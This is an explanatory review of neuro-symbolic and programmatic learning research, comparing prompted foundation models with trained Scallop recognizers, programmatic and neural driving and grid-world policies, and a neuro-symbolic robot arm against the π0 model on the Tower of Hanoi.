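A recognizer that learns its symbols from final answers can learn the wrong ones, and its training covers only one kind of data. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and usable for many tasks, and that data already includes digits, leaves and family relationships. A developer can therefore prompt a foundation model for the symbols instead of training a recognizer, then run the usual program on its output. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on five tasks and argues for prompting.

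### One program, two kinds of recognizer

Their main example of the trained approach is Scallop, a programming language based on the database query language Datalog. In Scallop, the recognizer's outputs become facts with probabilities, such as "the first digit is a 3, with probability 0.9". The program combines these facts into proofs of possible answers, such as 3 + 5 for a sum of 8. DeepProbLog considers all nine proofs of that sum, whereas Scallop can save time by keeping only the $k$ most likely and training the recognizer through those. According to *Scallop* (2023), DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000 sums of four digits, while Scallop with $k = 3$ processed 15,000 in 77 seconds.

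In the prompted version, no weights change. The foundation model gets an instruction, two to nine worked examples and one input, and outputs a symbol. Adding five digits takes five requests, one for each digit, and the program then sums the outputs.

| Task | Scallop (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted (%) | Best prompted model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5: add five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 81.5 | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
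| HWF5: evaluate a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators | 96.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 (Gemini) |
| Leaf: name a plant from the margin, shape and texture of a leaf | 81.1 | 40.5 | 50.9 (GPT-4o) |
| CLUTRR: work out how two people in a story are related | 40.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
| CLEVR: answer questions about rendered shapes | 75.0 | 76.5 | 90.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |

Training was more accurate on three tasks and prompting on two. A second trained system, ISED, did slightly better than Scallop on leaves, with 82.3%, but scored only 2.3% on the formulas. The large gap on Sum5 comes from a modest difference in accuracy per digit, which compounds over five digits. If errors are independent, Scallop reads about 99.5% of the digits correctly and Gemini about 96%.

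Stein and colleagues' first objection to training a special recognizer, which they call the compute pitfall, is that it brings less and less benefit as foundation models grow. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on CLEVR, for example, rose from 25% with 3 billion parameters to 65% with 7 billion and 90% with 72 billion. But their plot of accuracy against model size omits one of the five tasks, HWF5. On that task, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 25%, and InternVL2.5 fell from 14% with 38 billion parameters to zero with 78 billion. The larger InternVL2.5 scored 83% on Sum5, so it could clearly read digits, and it probably had trouble with the operators or with the format of its replies.

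The two wins for prompting also depend on how good the trained baseline was. *Scallop* reports accuracy on CLEVR comparable to NS-VQA, Yi and colleagues' pipeline, which scored 99.8%. Stein and colleagues got only 75.0% from Scallop, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Even the best prompted model would score about 10 points below NS-VQA, although NS-VQA needed pictures with labeled objects.

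The low CLUTRR score is easier to understand. For this task, *Scallop* uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which extracted 84.7% of the family relations correctly. At that rate, it would get all the relations in a five-step story right only about 44% of the time. RoBERTa is also pretrained, so the comparison is partly between an old language model and much larger new ones.

### Ambiguous images and added noise

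Some of Scallop's lead on images comes from inputs that are hard to interpret. In one Sum5 example, the last digit is labeled 2 but looks more like a 1. Gemini read it as a 1 and got the sum wrong, while Scallop read it as a 2. In another example, a folded leaf looks oblong, and Gemini classified it that way. Scallop classified it as elliptical, which is the usual shape for the species and the one the program needed.

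Stein and colleagues use the term "data pitfall" for a recognizer picking up the peculiarities of the one dataset it was trained on. They suggest that Scallop may have memorized the odd-looking 2. If the test digits were held out of training, as is usual, memorizing single images can't explain a 16-point lead. Scallop more likely learned how the people who wrote these digits form their 2s and how the dataset's labelers handled doubtful cases. That knowledge helps with other digits from the same source but may be useless or harmful elsewhere.

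To test this, Stein and colleagues added 3% Gaussian noise, small random changes to the pixels, which left the images easy to read. Accuracy on HWF5 fell by 21 points with the trained recognizer and by 6 with the prompted one. On Leaf, it fell by 11 and 6 points, respectively.

These drops support the claim that the trained recognizers are more fragile, but prompting was still less accurate on the noisy images. On HWF5, prompting lost 15 fewer points but started almost 26 behind, so it was still about 11 points behind on the noisy images. On Leaf, it started at least 31 points behind and narrowed the gap by only 5. At this level of noise, the trained recognizer was more accurate on both tasks for any mix of clean and noisy images.

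Stein and colleagues plotted accuracy on Sum5 as the noise increased. The earlier workshop version, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), shows sample digits with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 0.18 and 0.38. Scallop, which is trained, was ahead at low noise but fell below the prompted models, Gemini and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which lost much less accuracy. This is the familiar trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and generalization, but here both systems are neuro-symbolic and run the same addition program, so the difference has to come from the recognizers.

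The obvious possible explanation is that the foundation models were trained on far more varied images. The experiment doesn't isolate this factor, though, because the recognizers also differ in size, in design and in whether they learned through the program. Training a Scallop recognizer on some noisy digits would be an easy way to find out how much of the fragility comes from narrow data, but the experiment didn't include this test.

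### What the program adds under corruption

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, trained Scallop systems and ordinary networks on the same images. Both used the same kind of image-reading network, but the ordinary networks had further learned layers in place of the program. They then tested both on images with fog, blur, rotation and other corruptions. The table shows Scallop with the value of $k$ that did best on clean images. The corrupted scores are calculated from the share of accuracy that each system lost.

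| Task | Clean: network alone, Scallop (%) | Corrupted: network alone, Scallop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add five digits | 28.3, 96.8 | 11.8, 50.7 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5, 98.5 | 70.4, 85.3 |
| Name a plant from a leaf | 86.3, 85.0 | 60.2, 61.6 |
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2, 71.5 | 62.1, 58.2 |

The counting row is the most informative because both systems were almost equally accurate on clean images. On corrupted images, the program raised accuracy by 15 points without any broader training. So an exact rule can make a system more robust to changes in appearance, at least when the rule is simple arithmetic and the task combines several images. But Scallop still lost almost half its accuracy on corrupted sums, because correct addition can't fix misread digits.

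The program barely helped on leaves. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Scallop was about 6 points less accurate on clean photographs and 4 points less accurate on corrupted ones. The recognizer had to predict 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and a knowledge base turned these into a class. An airplane in flight may have its wheels up, so "has wheels" is true of the airplane but not visible in the photograph.

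### When the program asks for something the picture doesn't show

The same difficulty explains much of the 31-point gap on Leaf in the comparison by Stein and colleagues. The Leaf program, a decision tree taken from a plant database, may require knowing whether a leaf's edge is smooth or finely toothed, which often isn't visible in a photograph. A recognizer trained through the program can learn to output whichever edge type leads to the right species. Stein and colleagues call this "symbol hallucination" and call the general problem the "program pitfall", which includes both reasoning shortcuts and cases where an imperfect program gives the expected answer only when a symbol is wrong.

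One CLUTRR story shows how that can happen. Benjamin is Timothy's uncle, Timothy is William's father, and William is Connie's father. The question is how Benjamin is related to Connie, and the dataset's answer is "uncle". Gemini extracted every relation correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them. Scallop misread Benjamin as Timothy's son, which makes him William's brother and Connie's uncle, and so scored a point. (An uncle of one's grandfather is really a great-granduncle, which isn't among the answers the task allows.)

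To find out how common this is, Stein and colleagues looked at the questions that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong. Scallop had the true symbols in none of these cases on CLUTRR, 14% of them on CLEVR and 16% on Leaf. The CLEVR figure may overstate the problem. In one example, Scallop labeled a large sphere as small, but the answer didn't depend on that sphere.

Leaf has no labels for margin, shape and texture, so people had to judge whether Scallop's labels were correct. Ten people recruited online each judged 45 labels, spending an average of about eight seconds on each. They rejected 59% of the margin labels, 60% of the shape labels and 47% of the texture labels. Their agreement was low, at 0.32, 0.34 and 0.05 respectively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence that Scallop's labels were wrong and better evidence that people can't reliably see the features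 the program uses. If they can't, a more accurate recognizer would not close the gap.

Richards and colleagues found a clearer case when they tested Scallop on Pathfinder, a task of deciding whether a line connects two dots in a picture. Scallop's recognizer was supposed to locate the dots and the pieces of line, but it produced nearly the same pattern for every picture and switched a single dot on or off to signal the answer. Scallop was as accurate as an ordinary network, at about 73%, even though its symbols didn't describe what was in the picture.

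### The same model without the program

Stein and colleagues also asked Gemini to answer CLUTRR and CLEVR questions directly, reasoning step by step in words. Gemini was more accurate when it only supplied the symbols and the program did the reasoning. On CLUTRR, its accuracy with the program stayed fairly steady as the chain of family relations grew longer, while its direct answers were less accurate. On CLEVR, accuracy with the program was also higher and more stable as the questions became more complex. These results fit those of Chen and colleagues on pictures with three and seven shapes.

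The comparison covers only the two tasks on which prompting had beaten training, and both have a program that suits most questions. A direct answer might do better on Leaf, since a model can recognize a lemon leaf without deciding whether its edge is finely toothed. In a follow-up, *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a single fixed program causes problems when questions vary. Their newer method chooses between a direct answer and a model-written program for each question. They also concede that the symbols a foundation model extracts are not guaranteed to be faithful to the input.

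### Whether prompting should replace training

The workshop version concludes that prompting "can replace task-specific" training. The evidence is mixed, because training was more accurate on three of the five tasks and remained so on both tasks with scores reported at 3% noise. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and current models would probably read handwritten digits and operators better. That would narrow the gaps on Sum5 and HWF5, but not necessarily on Leaf.

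The argument about computation is weaker than it looks because it covers training but not use. Scallop's digit recognizer is a small network that trains in minutes, whereas a prompted system sends every new digit to a model with billions of parameters. Prompting takes less computation for a few hundred sums and needs almost no labeled data, but the small recognizer is the obvious choice for millions of sums or for a device without a connection.

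In the longer version of the paper, Stein and colleagues accept that small specialized models are useful where resources are limited, and suggest compressing foundation models to make them. For fields with little pretraining data, they recommend fine-tuning, which means training a foundation model further on examples from the task. They expect fine-tuning to be preferable to prompting in many cases, which considerably qualifies the paper's title.

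No one appears to have published a direct reply or replication, and work on training through programs continues. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (2026) still uses Scallop as a baseline, but notes that higher accuracy has been reported for a newer system, Dolphin, on various benchmarks. The comparison may therefore also understate the accuracy of systems trained through programs.

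Fine-tuning looks like the most promising of the three options, though Stein and colleagues didn't test it. *The role of foundation models in neuro-symbolic learning and reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) had already explored using foundation models to avoid the heavy labeling that neuro-symbolic pipelines often need. The best direct evidence for fine-tuning comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a broadly pretrained model on three-object pictures and found that their system also became more accurate on pictures with seven. However, those pictures were clean drawings, and nobody has yet run the noise test on a recognizer trained this way.

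## Driving and navigation policies written as programs

Much of the neuro-symbolic systems' trouble in the comparisons so far came from misreading pictures and sentences. An agent that receives its input as numbers, such as a car's engine speed and track position, doesn't have this problem and only has to choose actions. The rule it uses to choose them is called its policy. A neural policy is a network that turns the latest readings into an action. A programmatic policy is a short program that does the same thing, and a computer finds it by searching through possible programs.

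Neural policies usually come from reinforcement learning. The agent acts in a simulator and receives a reward $R$ after each action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{k+1}\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. From 2018 on, several groups reported that networks earned more reward where they had trained, while programs coped better with new tracks and larger mazes. A re-examination in 2025 traced much of that difference to the rewards and observations that the researchers had given the networks.

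### A program that imitates a network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In the simulator's practice mode, the policy uses readings from 29 sensors to set the car's acceleration and steering.

Searching for a good driving program is difficult because a small edit can turn a program that finishes the lap into one that hits a wall. Verma and colleagues' method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), therefore trains a neural policy first and then looks for a program that imitates it. People supply a "sketch", a grammar that limits the program's form. For TORCS, the sketch allowed PID controllers, which hold a quantity near a target, and conditions for switching between them.

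The search goes as follows:

1. The network drives a lap, and NDPS records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. NDPS lists program outlines that fit the sketch, giving priority to short ones, and tunes their constants so that their actions match the network's. It tries the closest imitators on the track and keeps the one that earns the most reward.
3. This program drives a lap. It may get into situations that the network never met, such as heading for a wall, so NDPS adds these situations to its records, along with what the network would have done in them.
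4. Among programs with a similar structure, NDPS picks the one closest to the network. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

If $e(h)$ is the program's action after the sensor history $h$, and $e_N(h)$ is the network's, the distance that NDPS minimizes is

$$\sum_{h} \lVert e(h)-e_N(h)\rVert.$$

One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. In simplified notation, it reads:

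```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    accelerate(PID(RPM, target = 0.44))
else:
    accelerate(PID(RPM, target = 0.40))
```

`TrackPos` is the car's distance from the center line, and `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program ignores the other 27 sensors. If $t$ is the target, $r_0$ the latest engine speed and $r_1$ the one before it, the controller's output is

$$3.97\,(t-r_0)+0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(t-r_i)+48.79\,(r_1-r_0).$$

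The first term pushes the engine toward the target, the second corrects errors that have persisted over the last five readings, and the third resists sudden changes. If the car is on the center line and its engine speed has held steady at 0.40, the output is about 0.16, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has instead just risen to 0.40 after holding at 0.39, the third term contributes −0.49 and the output falls to −0.33, although the engine is still below its target. The program therefore holds the engine near a fixed, moderate speed and changes it slowly, rather than finding the highest safe speed.

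Without the human-written sketch, the search found no program in twelve hours that could complete a lap. The same happened without step 3. With the sketch but no network to imitate, the search found a program that took more than two minutes on the easier of two training tracks, about twice as long as the NDPS program. It found none that could finish the harder track.

### Finishing on unfamiliar tracks

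The network lapped G-Track-1, the easier track, in 0:54, and the program took 1:01. On Aalborg, the harder track, the network took 1:49 and the program 2:38. For each training track, Verma and colleagues then tested both policies on two tracks they had not trained on. The program finished on all four new tracks, and the network crashed on all four.

Both policies completed the training tracks, but the program was slower. The share of driving on unfamiliar tracks at which the two policies would do equally well overall can't be calculated from these results without deciding how many seconds to add for a crash.

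The program also steered more smoothly, with a standard deviation in its steering actions of 0.13 on G-Track-1, compared with 0.60 for the network. It drove farther with faulty sensors, too. When `RPM` and `TrackPos` each had a 50% chance of returning no reading, the network crashed after 21 meters on G-Track-1 and the program after 1,976. Verma and colleagues picked these two sensors because the program depended on them, so the test was not designed to favor it.

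*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested programs in a larger experiment, with less favorable results. NDPS imitates a finished network, which may behave in ways that no short program can copy. The paper's new method, PROPEL, instead starts with a simple handwritten controller and adds a small neural correction to its actions. Reinforcement learning improves the correction while the program stays fixed, then a search finds a new program that imitates the two together, and the cycle repeats. Because the correction is small, the combined policy stays close to what a program can express.

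The researchers trained policies on five tracks, with 25 training runs per track, each using a different random seed. They tested the policies from each track on the other four, which makes 20 pairs of training and test tracks, and counted a pair as a crash if more than half the runs crashed. PROPEL's programs finished on 10 of the pairs and the networks on 2. This overstates the difference in generalization, because on two of the five tracks most of the networks had crashed in training and had little skill to transfer. Excluding the policies trained on those two tracks leaves 12 pairs, of which the programs finished on 5 and the networks on 2. The networks were faster on both pairs they finished, in one case taking 91 seconds compared with the programs' 201.

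The programs that transferred well were often slow. Programs trained on Alpine-2, the longest track, usually finished on three others, but on one track they took a median of 222 seconds per lap, compared with 94 for programs trained on that track. Most programs trained on the two easiest tracks crashed on each of the three harder ones. These results would be expected if programs succeeded on other tracks mainly because they had learned to drive carefully on a difficult one.

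Verma and colleagues also used PROPEL to learn decision trees, which choose actions by a series of yes/no tests. On the easiest track, the trees were about as fast as the networks (78 seconds versus 79). Verma and colleagues report that the trees generalized better than the networks, though less well than the programs, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference between the trees and the networks. The trees may have generalized better because of their form, or because PROPEL starts with a safe controller and changes it in small steps.

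### Rewarding caution

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the 2018 programs finished on new tracks because they drove slowly. If so, a network that drove slowly should finish as well. To test this, they changed one number in the reward:

$$\beta V_x\cos\theta-\lvert V_x\sin\theta\rvert-V_x\lvert d_l\rvert.$$

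$V_x$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d_l$ is the distance from the center line. The first term rewards progress along the track, the second penalizes sideways movement, and the third penalizes driving away from the center. The original reward uses $\beta = 1.0$, and the cautious version uses $\beta = 0.5$.

Every term contains the speed, so the reward for a car moving forward is $V_x(\beta\cos\theta-\lvert\sin\theta\rvert-\lvert d_l\rvert)$. Going faster raises the reward only when the bracket is positive. For a car that points 10 degrees off the track's direction and is 40% of the way from the center line to the edge, with $d_l$ scaled to be 1 at the edge, the bracket is 0.41 when $\beta = 1.0$, so speeding up raises the reward. When $\beta = 0.5$, the bracket is −0.08, so slowing down raises the reward. On a straight stretch near the center,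 going faster raises the reward with both values of $\beta$.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1.0 | Network, β = 0.5 | Successful seeds that finished, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 100% |
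| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 100% |

"Successful seeds" are those that learned to complete the training track. Only 13 of 30 seeds did so on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Counting every run, 9 of 30 could finish E-Road. The program's record of three out of three is not directly comparable, because NDPS starts with a network that can already drive. In the PROPEL experiments, NDPS crashed on the training tracks in exactly the same share of seeds as the networks it imitated.

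The Aalborg results are strong evidence for Rajabpour and colleagues' explanation, despite the small number of seeds. The cautious network never crashed and was faster than the program on the training track and both unfamiliar tracks, so a network can evidently represent a policy that works on all three.

The results on G-Track-1 are less clear. The program lapped 7 seconds slower than the original network and finished on both new tracks. The cautious network lapped 23 seconds slower and still crashed on the new tracks about a quarter to a third of the time, so the program had the better trade-off between speed and generalization. Rajabpour and colleagues report only two values of $\beta$, and a network with a value in between might lap in 1:01 and generalize as well as the program. They also conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would stop generalizing if their searches found faster programs,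 which nobody seems to have tested directly. They did not repeat the test with faulty sensors, in which the network crashed almost at once.

Other researchers have since explored how the reward affects generalization. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to search automatically for rewards that help a policy in environments absent from its training. Neural drivers can also do more now than the crashes of 2018 suggest. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neural policy generalized reliably in Gran Turismo 7, a far more realistic simulator, although the unfamiliar element there was the vehicle.

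### What the agent can see

In TORCS, both kinds of policy at least had the same rewards. In Karel, a grid world where a robot walks, turns and handles markers, the programs and some of the networks received different information.

Trivedi and colleagues used Karel in 2021 to test LEAPS, a system that searches for programs. LEAPS generates random programs in a small language with loops and conditions, then trains a network to compress each program into a list of numbers and reconstruct the program from that list. It also trains the network to give similar lists to programs that behave similarly. To solve a task, LEAPS searches over such lists, turns each candidate back into a program, and runs it to measure its reward.

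A Karel program can check only whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether there is a marker in its own cell. One of the neural policies that Trivedi and colleagues compared with LEAPS received the entire grid as input. A 100×100 grid gives that policy a very different input from the 8×8 or 12×12 grids used in training, but the four local checks work the same way on a grid of any size. An agent with only these checks can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which gets it out of both small and large mazes.

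In the stair-climbing task, the robot's local view can look the same on the way up and on the way down, so a network that reacts only to the current view must do the same thing in both cases. To address this, Trivedi and colleagues tried an LSTM, a network with a memory, on the local view. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network its own last action as an additional input. The scores below are average returns, and the best possible score is 1.00.

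| Task | LEAPS: small grid, 100×100 | Network with full view: small, 100×100 | LSTM with local view: small, 100×100 | Plain network with local view and last action: small, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
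| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The plain network generalized perfectly on four of the five tasks, matching LEAPS on two and easily beating it on the other two. Every system failed on the large Harvester grid. LEAPS's programs also did much worse on the larger TopOff grid, so writing a policy as a program didn't guarantee that it would scale.

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the network's success to sparse observations combined with a simple design. An input with few features contains few spurious cues, and a plain network is easier to train than an LSTM. The LSTM also had the local view but often failed even on the small grids. The comparison favors the plain network in one respect, because Rajabpour and colleagues chose its settings in a broad search, whereas the other rows are Trivedi and colleagues' original scores.

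I would not call this a win for end-to-end learning from raw input, though.

The plain network used no explicit program, but it relied on the same description of the world as the programs did. The four checks in its input are symbols that people chose when they designed the Karel language.

### Getting out of a parking space

In the Parking task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The gap between them is 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. A tighter gap requires more back-and-forth moves, so the policy has to repeat a pattern more often than in training.

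Inala and colleagues introduced the task in 2020 along with programmatic state machines, which suit such repetition. A state machine has a few modes, each with a fixed action, and conditions for switching between them. In one mode, the car drives forward and steers left. When the car in front is closer than 0.30, the machine switches to a second mode, in which the car reverses and steers right. The machine alternates between these two modes until the car has cleared the one in front, then switches to a third mode, in which the car straightens out. Two alternating procedures learn the machine. The "teacher" procedure searches for action sequences that earn a high reward and that a state machine could roughly reproduce. The "student" procedure then groups the actions into modes and searches for the switching conditions.

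Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies and tested each of them from 100 starting positions.

| Measure | State machines: training, test | Networks: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of starting positions solved | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.86, 0.18 |
| Share of models that solved all 100 | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.40, 0.00 |

The state machines' average success fell only 10 points from the wide gaps to the narrow ones, while the networks' fell 68. The networks still averaged 60 points higher on the wide, in-domain gaps and 2 points higher on the narrow, out-of-domain ones, so no mix of the two would favor the state machines on this measure. However, two of the 30 state machines were flawless, compared with none of the 15 networks.

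That difference could easily be luck. It is more useful to compare only the models that solved every training position, because those looked ready to use. Two state machines and six networks did so. Both state machines apparently solved every test position as well, but none of the networks did. If the kind of policy made no difference, the chance that the two successes would both be state machines would be 1 in 28. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, but they give some reason to prefer state machines here if one can train many policies and discard the bad ones.

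### Expressible and findable

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the later version of the study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts these results into a general form. A way of representing policies allows generalization if it can express a policy that generalizes and the search can find that policy. The paper argues that the small languages in the earlier studies could express much the same policies as neural networks, and that changes to the rewards and observations helped the networks' training find ones that generalize.

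The neural policies failed for different reasons. On the Karel staircase, a network without memory couldn't represent the right policy until it received its last action as input. In TORCS, a network could represent a careful driving policy all along, but training with the original reward produced a reckless one. In parking, the difficulty seems to be finding the right policy. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that an LSTM could in principle represent the state machine, and that even a decision tree could if it received the last action, but they found no neural policy that generalized reliably.

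Programs can fail the second condition too. Verma and colleagues' full policy language contained good driving programs, since the sketch only restricted that language, but the search never found one without the sketch. LEAPS's low scores may also be partly due to its search. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, found that searching directly among programs worked better than searching LEAPS's lists of numbers. Another approach is to train a continuous approximation of a program with gradients, like a network. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, note that performance drops significantly when the approximation is converted into an actual program.

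The criterion explains little, since a search that finds a generalizing policy has by definition produced one. It also leaves open why training would find such a policy. On G-Track-1, training found the better policy as measured by reward on that track, but nothing in that reward favored a policy that would also work on E-Road. Something else has to favor generalization, such as a preference for short programs, an input with few features or a penalty for risky speed. People chose all of these with some idea of what the new situations would be like.

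### A maze with wide corridors

If the usual benchmarks are too easy for networks, a better one should test something that programs do well and networks don't. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest tasks that require a data structure such as a stack or a queue, and give SparseMaze as an example. Its corridors are two cells wide, so the robot doesn't always have a wall on its right to follow. Policies are trained on 20×20 mazes and tested on 100×100 mazes.

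The neural policy was a GRU, a network with a memory similar to an LSTM's. Its average return was 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones. Rajabpour and colleagues generated the programs with FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. After 21 rounds, it produced a Python program that scored 1.00 on both maze sizes.

The program uses breadth-first search. It puts the robot's starting cell in a queue, then repeatedly takes the first cell from the queue and adds that cell's unvisited neighbors to the end. Because it reaches nearer cells before farther ones, the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one, in a maze of any size.

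As a test of programs against networks, however, SparseMaze has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in the older benchmarks. They describe the task as one for an agent that senses only the cells around it, but the FunSearch prompt included instructions for reading the positions of all the walls, the robot and the goal, and the finished program uses all of this information. They acknowledge that breadth-first search has to "jump around" between distant cells. The program can do so because it works out the whole route on the map before the robot moves. A robot without a map would have to walk back and forth between those cells. The program is therefore a planner, closer to those that direct robot arms than to a policy that reacts to each new observation.

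The two methods also started with different knowledge. Qwen 2.5-Coder, the language model in FunSearch, was pretrained on a great deal of code, and breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm. The GRU had to learn from scratch, with a reward that it might rarely reach by chance. The 1.00 comes from a single run of FunSearch, so it doesn't show how often FunSearch succeeds, whereas the network was trained with 30 seeds. Because the network failed on the small mazes it trained on, its score on the large ones doesn't measure generalization.

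The task may not need a queue, because the robot is rewarded for reaching the goal by any route. The mazes are generated by depth-first carving, which normally leaves no loops. In a maze without loops, a robot that finds a wall and keeps it on its right will eventually pass along both sides of every corridor. When the corridors are two cells wide, this takes it through practically every cell. Such a policy would need little memory, so the GRU's failure may be another case where training did not find a policy that the network could express.

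A fairer comparison would give the map to both sides or neither, and would score the length of the route. Networks may still struggle with longer routes. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong (2026) tested language models on shortest-path problems and found that they did well on unfamiliar maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend that limit, and extra computation during answering didn't remove it.

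## Robots that move blocks by rules

A robot arm that stacks or sorts objects has to choose an order of moves and carry out each one, closing and opening its gripper in the right places. End-to-end models for this work, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray" and output short sequences of arm movements. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision-language model, train it further on recordings of robots doing many tasks, and fine-tune it for a specific task.

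In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues compared a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a neuro-symbolic system on the Tower of Hanoi. The neuro-symbolic system was far more accurate on both the familiar version of the puzzle and an unfamiliar one. It is harder to determine how much of its lead comes from symbols.

### A planner with small controllers

Both systems control a simulated arm. Blocks replace the puzzle's disks and flat areas replace its pegs, which makes grasping easier. The arm is not allowed to put a larger block on a smaller one. Moving a tower of $n$ blocks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so three blocks need 7 and four need 15.

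The end-to-end model is π0, an open-weight VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned it on recorded games with the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi".

The rival system uses a method from Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. It stores the rules of the task in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. In PDDL, a state $s$ is a set of facts. An action $a$ is allowed if all its preconditions are among those facts, and it then deletes some facts and adds others:

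$$\text{if } \mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s,\quad s' = (s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a))\cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Suppose a small block sits on a medium one, and the right-hand area is empty. The small block can move to that area only if nothing is on top of the block and nothing is in the area. The move deletes the facts "small is on medium" and "right is clear", and adds "small is on right" and "medium is clear".

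The system learns these rules from demonstrations, each of which shows the arm picking up one block and putting it down. A person labels the type of action and compares snapshots to mark which demonstrations begin or end in the same arrangement of blocks. The result is a graph in which the nodes are arrangements and the links are moves. A logic solver then looks for the simplest set of facts and actions that would produce exactly this graph. It assumes that the graph is complete and treats any missing move as forbidden, which lets it infer the rule about block sizes.

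To play, the system locates the blocks with an object detector and a small model that estimates their positions in space. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of allowed moves that leads to the goal. The system divides each move into stages such as reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing, and each stage has its own small neural controller. These controllers are diffusion policies, networks trained to remove random noise added to demonstrated movements. In use, they start with pure noise and turn it into a movement.

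A controller receives only the positions of the objects involved in the current move, measured from the gripper. If the target block is 5 centimeters to the gripper's left, the input is the same no matter where they are on the table or what other blocks are nearby.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar towers

Duggan and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy of π0 to follow commands such as "Pick the red block". During the test, they gave it a perfect plan, one command at a time.

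| Measure | π0, end-to-end | π0 with a perfect plan | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed (%) | 87.0 | 59.6 | 99.0 |
| Three-block games completed (%) | 34.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Four-block games completed (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Average progress, three blocks (%) | 49.6 | 23.9 | 97.3 |
| Average progress, four blocks (%) | 2.5 | 3.6 | 84.4 |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
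| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

π0's training data included the three-block game used in the test but no four-block games. The in-domain cost of the neuro-symbolic system is therefore −61 points and its out-of-domain gain is 78, so it wins at any mix of the two.

Training the neuro-symbolic system took 34 minutes. Fine-tuning π0 took about 40 hours and used about 80 times as much energy, not counting its original pretraining. Most of the saving probably comes from training small networks instead of a model with more than two billion parameters, rather than from using symbols. The neuro-symbolic system needed no graphics processor to run. π0 used about 27 times as much energy per completed three-block game, partly because it failed more often.

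### What each system had to work with

π0 had more demonstrations, while the neuro-symbolic system had more information about each one. π0's 300 training episodes comprised 150 complete three-block games and 150 that began from other legal positions. The neuro-symbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking and never on a complete game. Both received the same two camera views and readings from the arm, and both produced the same kind of movement commands.

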